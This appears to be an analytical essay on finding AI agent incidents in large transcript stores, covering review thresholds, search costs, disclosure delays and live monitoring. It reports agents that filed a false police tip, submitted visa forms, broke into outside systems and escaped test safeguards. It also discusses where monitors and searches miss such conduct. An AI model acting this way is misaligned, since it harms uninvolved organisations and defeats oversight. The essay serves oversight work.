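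Psychologists have studied this problem with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images and varied how often a tool was present. People missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare. They also gave up sooner on images where they saw no tool.

*Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, offers one explanation. Imagine that a reader forms a rough suspicion score for each flagged run. Harmless runs average 0, real incidents average *d*, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The reader confirms any run above some threshold. If *h* is the number of harmless runs for each real one, and *c* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

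threshold = *d*/2 + ln(*h* × *c*)/*d*

The threshold rises as incidents become rarer. With *d* = 2.5, the results are:

| Share of flags that are real | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Incidents missed | Harmless runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Same as a false alarm | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 in 220 | Same as a false alarm | 3.41 | 82% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 220 | About 220 times a false alarm | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |

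The reader is equally good at telling incidents from harmless runs in all three rows. In the second row, a reader who tries to be right as often as possible misses about four incidents in five, so a manager who judges readers by their overall accuracy encourages them to miss incidents. In the third row, the reader treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm and recovers the lost recall, but has to send about 210 of 2,000 harmless runs for a full check.

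Real readers don't calculate their thresholds, and the formula can't be used to predict how far those thresholds would move. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect mostly disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that many of the misses were slips. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the effect in clinical practice too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, they added mammograms with known results to radiologists' routine work, and the radiologists missed more cancers there than in a test session where cancer was common.

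None of these experiments involved reading logs. The effect may be smaller for logs, because someone who spends ten minutes on a transcript has more time to reconsider than someone who glances at a picture. However, the reader also has many more chances to stop reading a long transcript early.

Searchers can make cases worth confirming less rare in the readers' queue by mixing in staged incidents. Adding 50 to the roughly 2,000 flags in the worked example would raise the share worth confirming from about 0.45% to about 3%. Searchers could also count how many staged incidents each reader misses. Airports do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. One person needs to keep a list of the staged cases and remove them after the reading, so that nobody contacts a company about a break-in that didn't happen. Readers should also be able to reopen a case they have rejected.

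### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, through a form on a website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal.

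The transcript could show that the model had sent the form, but only the police could confirm what happened to it afterwards. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of the submission until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam. Both organisations had had a record of the event since July, but the police had not read theirs, and Anthropic had not recognised that its own showed a problem.

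Whether this was unauthorised depends on the police's permission as well as the developer's. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A reviewer working only from that list might have cleared the run, unless the reviewer counted false evidence in a murder case as destructive. But the police had put up the form for people with real information and had not agreed to receive test data. In step 4 above, a reviewer should therefore ask what the system's owner would accept as well as what the developer allowed.

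The model's intent is also uncertain. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change this view. A reader looking for deception could accept that explanation and dismiss the flag, even though the false statement would still have reached a police system.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the police department's dates for what followed. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The delay therefore has two parts:

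72 days to discover + 9 days to notify = 81 days

Better searching could have shortened the first part. The length of the second depends on how quickly a company checks a case, decides that it matters and finds the right person to tell.

A long delay can also let the same process cause more incidents. The police say Anthropic told them that it had ended the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. If that process kept running through the summer, it had more than two months to submit other forms. After confirming such a case, searchers should pull every run by the same process, including those with low scores, because whatever allowed the first incident was also present in those runs.

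Anthropic's October report describes in general terms how the company found these cases. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, reproduces the passage in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), which quotes the report at length. Anthropic identified "most of these cases" through the transcript review that it began in July. The review first covered cybersecurity evaluations and later extended to many more runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed access on purpose. Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as the four break-ins, and only then for less severe ones.

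The word "most" leaves open whether the review found the police tip or somebody came across it in another way. It is also unclear from the passage whether the search of 481 million transcripts excluded the run or covered it without flagging it. The search may have covered the run without flagging it because it was looking for break-ins, and a false tip is not a break-in. If so, the criteria were too narrow, the reviewer was not at fault, and rereading the same transcripts with broader criteria would find more such cases. Anthropic could check whether the search covered the run by looking for its transcript in the list from that search.

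### Delays in other cases

Another case that emerged in October had taken longer to come to light than the tip. According to PJ Media, the US State Department says an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications on the department's live website in August 2025 and another in May 2026. Anthropic told officials on October 8. The department processed none of the applications, but here, too, an organisation had held the evidence in its own system for months.

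| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | July 25–28, 2026 | July 28 | By August 5 | At most 11 days |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 | 81 days |
| First 19 visa forms | August 2025 | Probably late September 2026 | October 8, 2026 | More than 13 months |
| Last visa form | May 2026 | Probably late September 2026 | October 8, 2026 | More than 4 months |

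August 5 is the latest possible date, because AISI says it notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) linked to the report that day. The late-September dates for the visa forms are an inference from the White House statement about Anthropic's October cases. The statement, quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, refers to "various prior incidents" on government and other systems.

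AISI's delay was much shorter because its alert came from monitoring already running, while Anthropic found its cases by going back through old runs. The comparison favours AISI because the table includes only the AISI case that set off an alert. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. If it finds any, those cases will also have delays of months.

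On October 9, US officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. PJ Media notes that the statement set no penalties. Such a rule could shorten the nine days between discovery and notice in the police case, but it would not shorten the 72 days before discovery unless companies also had to search for incidents.

### Incidents that outsiders noticed first

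Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without naming a culprit, and that OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. METR later read about 1,300 transcripts and confirmed that OpenAI's logs held a large part of the evidence. But Hugging Face needed only its own records to announce the intrusion, so the disclosure did not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI had chosen the right logs, used the right patterns or believed the agents' explanations.

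A press report can also bring an incident to light, but the developer may have known about it earlier. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. Sunny, in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, writes that OpenAI "chose not to disclose" the incident until the news agency made it public. If so, OpenAI already knew about the incident, and the delay in disclosure is not evidence that a search of its logs had missed something. To judge the search, one would need to know when OpenAI first learned of the incident and from what source.

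Outsiders often cannot tell whose agent they are looking at. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website, which the research lab Transluce recorded. The agents were presumably connected with OpenAI, but that attribution is tentative. In the AISI incident, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public was suspicious enough to open a file only in an isolated environment. Although both saw that something was wrong, neither would have had an obvious way to trace it to a government testing body. AISI learned of the activity from its own network.

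Developers can help by searching their logs for the traces that outsiders report. A website address, an account name or an unusual phrase from a form is a very specific pattern, so a mechanical search for it across every log store is cheap and produces few false alarms. The place where the trace turns up also shows which stage of an earlier search had failed:

| Where the trace turns up | Most likely failure |
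|---|---|
| In a transcript that people read and dismissed | Confirmation by people |
| In a transcript that the model reviewer scored low | Model review |
| In a transcript that the pattern search discarded | Pattern search |
| In a store outside the selected set | Preselection |
| In no log | Missing or deleted logs, or another organisation's agent |

Such a diagnosis is worth making even for a minor incident. If the Philadelphia police had noticed the tip in July and asked AI developers about it, Anthropic could have searched for the website's name and found the run within hours. If the run had been in a store that the July review left out, Anthropic would have been warned about that store before it announced its results.

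### The bias towards visible harm

Outside evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the developer's search, but it is more likely to reveal incidents that somebody can see. Outsiders can reveal an incident only if its effects reach them, they recognise those effects as unusual, and they tell someone who can connect the effects with an AI system. A break-in that interrupts a service may meet all three conditions, but a form that lands in a spam folder doesn't meet the first, because nobody sees it.

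The police and the State Department learned about the false submissions only from Anthropic. Two of the three companies in Anthropic's July disclosure also learned about the break-ins only from Anthropic. Even institutions with security staff can overlook an agent's actions when those actions don't break anything.

A rough calculation shows how far this can distort the picture. Suppose there are 10 incidents, of which 3 cause visible disruption and 7 do not. Outsiders notice 80% of the disruptive ones and 5% of the others. On average they will reveal

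3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.05 = 2.75 incidents

About 87% of the incidents that other evidence reveals will be disruptive, although only 30% of all incidents are. Someone who studied only the revealed cases would conclude that agents rarely cause harm without disruption. A log search that is also more likely to find disruptive cases would seem to confirm this, and an estimate of the total number of incidents that combined the two sources would be too low.

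Reporters also favour dramatic incidents. The false tip drew headlines because it concerned a murder, while another of Anthropic's October cases, in which Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying, is much less newsworthy. Publicity also depends on which organisation was affected. A government department can issue a statement and expect reporters to read it, but the owner of a small website who finds odd entries in a contact form will probably delete them.

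If searchers base their next search only on incidents that victims noticed, they will write patterns for stolen data, broken services and malicious code. Those patterns would miss an agent that changed a few records in a database nobody checks, and the victim would be unlikely to notice the change and give searchers an example of it.

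## Comparing broad sweeps, preselected sets and samples

To find incidents that no outsider notices, searchers have to read logs that nobody has complained about. How many they can afford to read depends on the cost per log of filtering, model review and human review.

### What a search costs

The cost of a staged search is

total cost = *N* × *c*₁ + *F* × *c*₂ + *E* × *c*₃

Here *N* is the number of transcripts, and *c*₁ is the cost of running the filter on one. The filter flags *F* transcripts, and a model reviews each at a cost of *c*₂. The model escalates *E* of those, and a person checks each at a cost of *c*₃.

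If the average transcript has 20,000 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens, one model review costs two cents, double the price in the earlier examples. Reviewing all 481 million transcripts would cost about $9.6 million. Reviewing only the 9.2 million that passed Anthropic's filter would cost about $184,000, plus about $48,000 to run the filter on the full collection, assuming it costs a hundredth of a cent per transcript.

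If a person paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged transcript, each check costs $20, as much as 1,000 model reviews. Human review therefore costs more than model review whenever the model flags more than one transcript in 1,000. At that rate, a model review of all 481 million transcripts would leave 481,000 for people to check, and the total cost would be about $19 million.

The assumed $1 is realistic for a mid-range model in late 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* offers a 50% discount for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests and wait for the results. At batch prices, the input alone would cost:

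| Model | Price per million input tokens | 9.2 million transcripts | 481 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.05 | $9,200 | $481,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 | $184,000 | $9.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 | $368,000 | $19.2 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 | $736,000 | $38.5 million |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for all four models. A 500-token verdict adds about 12% to the cost of reading a 20,000-token transcript, while writing 4,000 tokens of reasoning before the verdict doubles the cost. These are the prices charged to customers. A developer that runs its own model pays for the computing instead and has less capacity for other work.

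The cost rises in proportion to transcript length. At 500,000 tokens, a length that *Classifier Context Rot* describes as common for coding agents, Sonnet 5.5 would cost $4.6 million for the smaller group and about $240 million for the larger one.

A few long runs can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 99% of runs take 20 steps and 20,000 tokens, while 1% take 1,000 steps and a million tokens. The average run is about 30,000 tokens. But at the rate of accidental matches used earlier, the filter would pass on about 63% of the long runs and only 2% of the short ones. Long runs would then make up about a quarter of the transcripts that reach the model, raising their average length to about 257,000 tokens. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts of that average length would cost about $2.4 million, 13 times the first estimate. Searchers should therefore measure the length of a sample of flagged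 transcripts before setting a budget.

Splitting long transcripts can also save money. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. At batch prices, a 150,000-token transcript costs about 3.8 cents to read whole and about 0.8 cents to read in two halves.

### Four designs on one store

Take the earlier store of 100 million transcripts with 10 incidents, and suppose that six of the incidents are in a set of 100,000 hacking exercises with known internet access. Searchers could use any of four designs:

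- **Deep reading of the preselected set.** Opus 5.5 reads each exercise twice, with and without the agent's reasoning. It catches 95% of the incidents there and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless runs.
- **Pattern sweep, then model review.** The patterns pass on 2 million transcripts, including 8 of the 10 incidents.
- **Random sample.** A model reviews one million transcripts.
- **Model review of everything.** A model reviews all 100 million transcripts.

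In the last three designs, the reviewer costs two cents per transcript, catches 90% of the incidents it reads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. The models can do 2 million readings a day. Five people check the flags in random order, 240 per working day, and recognise every real incident. Choosing the set takes a day, and writing and running the patterns takes two days.

| Design | Cost | Expected time to first find | Time to finish | Expected recall | What finding nothing would show |
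|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected set | $18,000 | 1.5 days | 3 days | 57% | Probably no incidents in the set; nothing about the other 99.9 million transcripts |
| Pattern sweep | $90,000 | 4 days | 11 days | 72% | Probably fewer than three incidents |
| Random sample | $40,000 | Finds nothing 91% of the time | 5 days | 0.9% | No more than about 330 incidents |
| Everything | $4 million | 42 days | 417 days | 90% | Probably no more than one incident |

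The last column applies when the searchers don't know what the store contains but have measured their recall on planted cases that resemble the real ones.

Having a model review every run gives the highest recall but takes more than a year and a half, because people have to check about 100,000 false alarms. Their time accounts for half the cost. Compared with the pattern sweep, this approach finds 1.8 more incidents for an extra $3.9 million, or more than $2 million each. If people checked the highest-scoring runs first, they would probably find the first incident much sooner.

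The random sample costs about $440,000 per expected incident, the same as reviewing everything, because the cost and the expected number of incidents shrink in the same proportion. Random sampling is much better suited to studying common behaviour. AISI, for instance, increasingly analyses transcripts alongside its test scores, partly to understand how agents fail. If agents give up early in 5% of runs, a random sample of 400 should contain about 20 examples.

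The preselected set costs only about $3,200 per expected incident, but that figure depends on how well the searchers chose the set. If it held two of the incidents instead of six, recall would fall to 19% while the total cost would stay almost the same. The searchers might still think the search had gone well, because they would see two confirmed cases.

At current prices, a cheap model could also replace the patterns. Haiku 5.5 could read all 100 million transcripts for about $100,000 if none exceeded 100,000 tokens, which is $90,000 more than the pattern search. If it forwarded the same number of transcripts but kept nine incidents instead of eight, each additional incident found would cost about $100,000. A model might recognise a harmful action described in words that nobody had thought to search for, but searchers should test its recall first.

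### Where the next dollar does most good

Suppose the searchers have completed the pattern sweep and have some money left. The table compares four ways to spend it, using invented but plausible gains:

| Extra work | Extra cost | Extra incidents expected | Cost per extra incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider set: add a forgotten store of 5 million transcripts that holds one more incident | $14,500 | 0.72 | about $20,000 |
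| Looser filter: pass on 15 million transcripts instead of 2 million, keeping 9 incidents instead of 8 | $520,000 | 0.9 | about $580,000 |
| Different second reviewer: read the 2 million again without the agents' reasoning | $80,000 | 0.4 | $200,000 |
| More human reading: check the 2,000 runs that scored just below the threshold | $40,000 | 0.2 | $200,000 |

The cost of the wider set includes $10,000 for finding the store and getting access to it. The wider set looks like the best purchase only if we assume the store contains an incident, which the searchers don't know in advance. If the chance is only one in ten, the cost rises to about $200,000 per expected incident, the same as for the second reviewer, so searchers should start with forgotten stores that resemble places where they have already found incidents, such as other exercises by the same partner.

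The figure for the second reviewer depends on it catching half the incidents the first one missed. If both make the same mistakes, the $80,000 would buy only more false alarms. Anthropic's test on the Mythos 5 run is some evidence that reviewing the logs without the reasoning can avoid these shared mistakes.

More human review is much better value if reviewers are dismissing real incidents. If they wrongly reject a fifth of the incidents that reach them, a second reviewer checking all 2,000 flags could recover up to 1.4 incidents for $40,000, or about $28,000 each. Adding staged incidents to the queue would show whether reviewers are making this mistake.

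The looser filter creates the most work of the options here because it sends another 13 million transcripts to the model and about 13,000 more false alarms to people. Searchers could reduce that work by adding patterns for specific tools that can reach outside systems, instead of accepting every web address.

### Speed and completeness

A fast search of a small set is often the best first step, because victims can act on one confirmed incident without knowing how many there are in total. They can change a stolen password or repair altered data while the wider search continues. In July 2026, Anthropic notified the affected organisations four days after it began its review. It also gave PyPI, the software repository that had hosted the malicious package, technical details that could help identify related activity.

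But a fast search gives only a minimum count, and the few cases it finds can suggest patterns that later evidence doesn't support. In its July post, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models involved had stopped after recognising a real target. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that more tests were needed.

Later evidence was more mixed. The newest model rarely stopped when Anthropic restarted its run from the same point, and an older model in the fourth incident had repeatedly tried to abandon its task. In a simulated exercise, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, compared with 82% for the newer Mythos 5. Models newer than Mythos 5 did much better, but Opus 5, at 31%, did no better than Opus 4.7.

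Searchers can get the benefits of both approaches by doing them in turn:

1. Search the most suspicious set immediately, and notify affected organisations as soon as people confirm each case.
2. Publish the first count as a minimum, together with the rule that chose the set and a list of stores not yet searched.
3. Run the pattern sweep over the whole store, including the first set.
4. Publish the second count with a measured recall, and correct any earlier claims that no longer hold.

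In the hypothetical store, the two searches together would cost $108,000. If the patterns match three of the four incidents that lie outside the preselected set, the combined search would find at least 8.4 of the 10 incidents on average. That is more than the pattern sweep would find alone, and the first victims would find out more than two days sooner.

Including the first set also tests the sweep, if the sweep's designers don't know what the first search found. If an organisation has too few qualified staff to keep two teams separate, planted cases are a better check.

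### One-off searches and continuous review

A one-off search reads old logs, while continuous review reads each run while it is under way or soon after it ends. Reading each run the next day costs about as much as a one-off search, because the model reads each run once either way. At the pattern sweep's prices, a developer with one million runs a day would pay about $900 a day, or $330,000 a year. If the developer instead ran a single sweep at the end of the year, the average incident would go unnoticed for six months.

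Live monitoring can prevent harm, which searching past logs cannot do. In August 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

This is much more expensive if the monitor rereads the whole transcript before each action. Take a run of 500 actions with 1,000 tokens each:

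| Method, using Sonnet 5.5 | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reading afterwards, at the batch price | 500,000 | $0.50 |
| Full rereading before every action | about 125 million | about $250 |
| The same, with stored text reused at a discount | about 125 million | about $14 |

Live monitoring also can't use the batch discount, because the agent has to wait for each answer. Giving the monitor only the latest actions would cut most of the cost, but the monitor could then miss an attack whose steps are far apart.

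People can become a bottleneck in continuous review. At one million runs a day, the reviewer raises about 20 false alarms, which one person can check in less than half a day. At three million, it raises about 60, but one person can check only 48, so the backlog grows by about 12 a day. Similarly, in spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each flagged one. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to overhaul the system, and it flagged more than 10% of them during that time.

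Monitoring during training also risks teaching a model to avoid whatever triggers the monitor. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this. Reading old logs doesn't create that incentive unless the results influence later training.

Continuous review can also reveal weaknesses early enough for engineers to fix them before an incident. When Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations in August, it found that models had used various misconfigurations in their test environments, though none had led to a break-in outside those environments.

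Continuous review can't replace occasional searches of old logs, because it applies the criteria the developer had at the time. When a developer discovers a new kind of incident, the archive may already contain earlier examples that received low scores. Testing 100 million old transcripts for one new pattern would cost about $10,000 at the assumed price, plus the cost of reviewing any matches. The developer should also add the new kind to its continuous review. After its four incidents, Anthropic started running an additional classifier on internal use of its models, with instructions aimed at similar behaviour.

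### Limits on access

A wide search may cover customers' documents, working passwords and private information about people an agent came across. Contracts or privacy law may forbid the searchers from reading some of this material, or require the developer to delete it before anyone searches. Searchers should then report the size of each log store they left out and the reason, so that readers don't assume it contained no incidents.

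They can still search some sensitive logs without showing much to people. A pattern search can run where the logs are stored and return only the number of matches. A model reviewer can return a score and the relevant action numbers, and people can open only the runs it escalates. But every false alarm exposes a harmless transcript to a human reader, so better precision protects privacy as well as saving money. In the invented store, the pattern sweep would expose about 2,000 harmless transcripts, and model review of everything would expose about 100,000.

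Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can check. In July, Anthropic said it would release one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others for now to protect the affected organisations. Outside investigators can see more under an agreement, as METR can at Anthropic, or by working on site, as METR did at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR received no payment for that work. Any copies of logs sent elsewhere must also be protected, and attackers have already probed METR's public systems.

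A few investigators can't read a large store of logs themselves, even with full access. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same level of access as employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right if auditing means reading logs, because at ten minutes per transcript, six people could read about 66,000 in a year, or one in every 7,300 of the transcripts in Anthropic's large search. They could achieve much more by checking the inventory for missing stores, planting test cases, and running their own search on Anthropic's computers.
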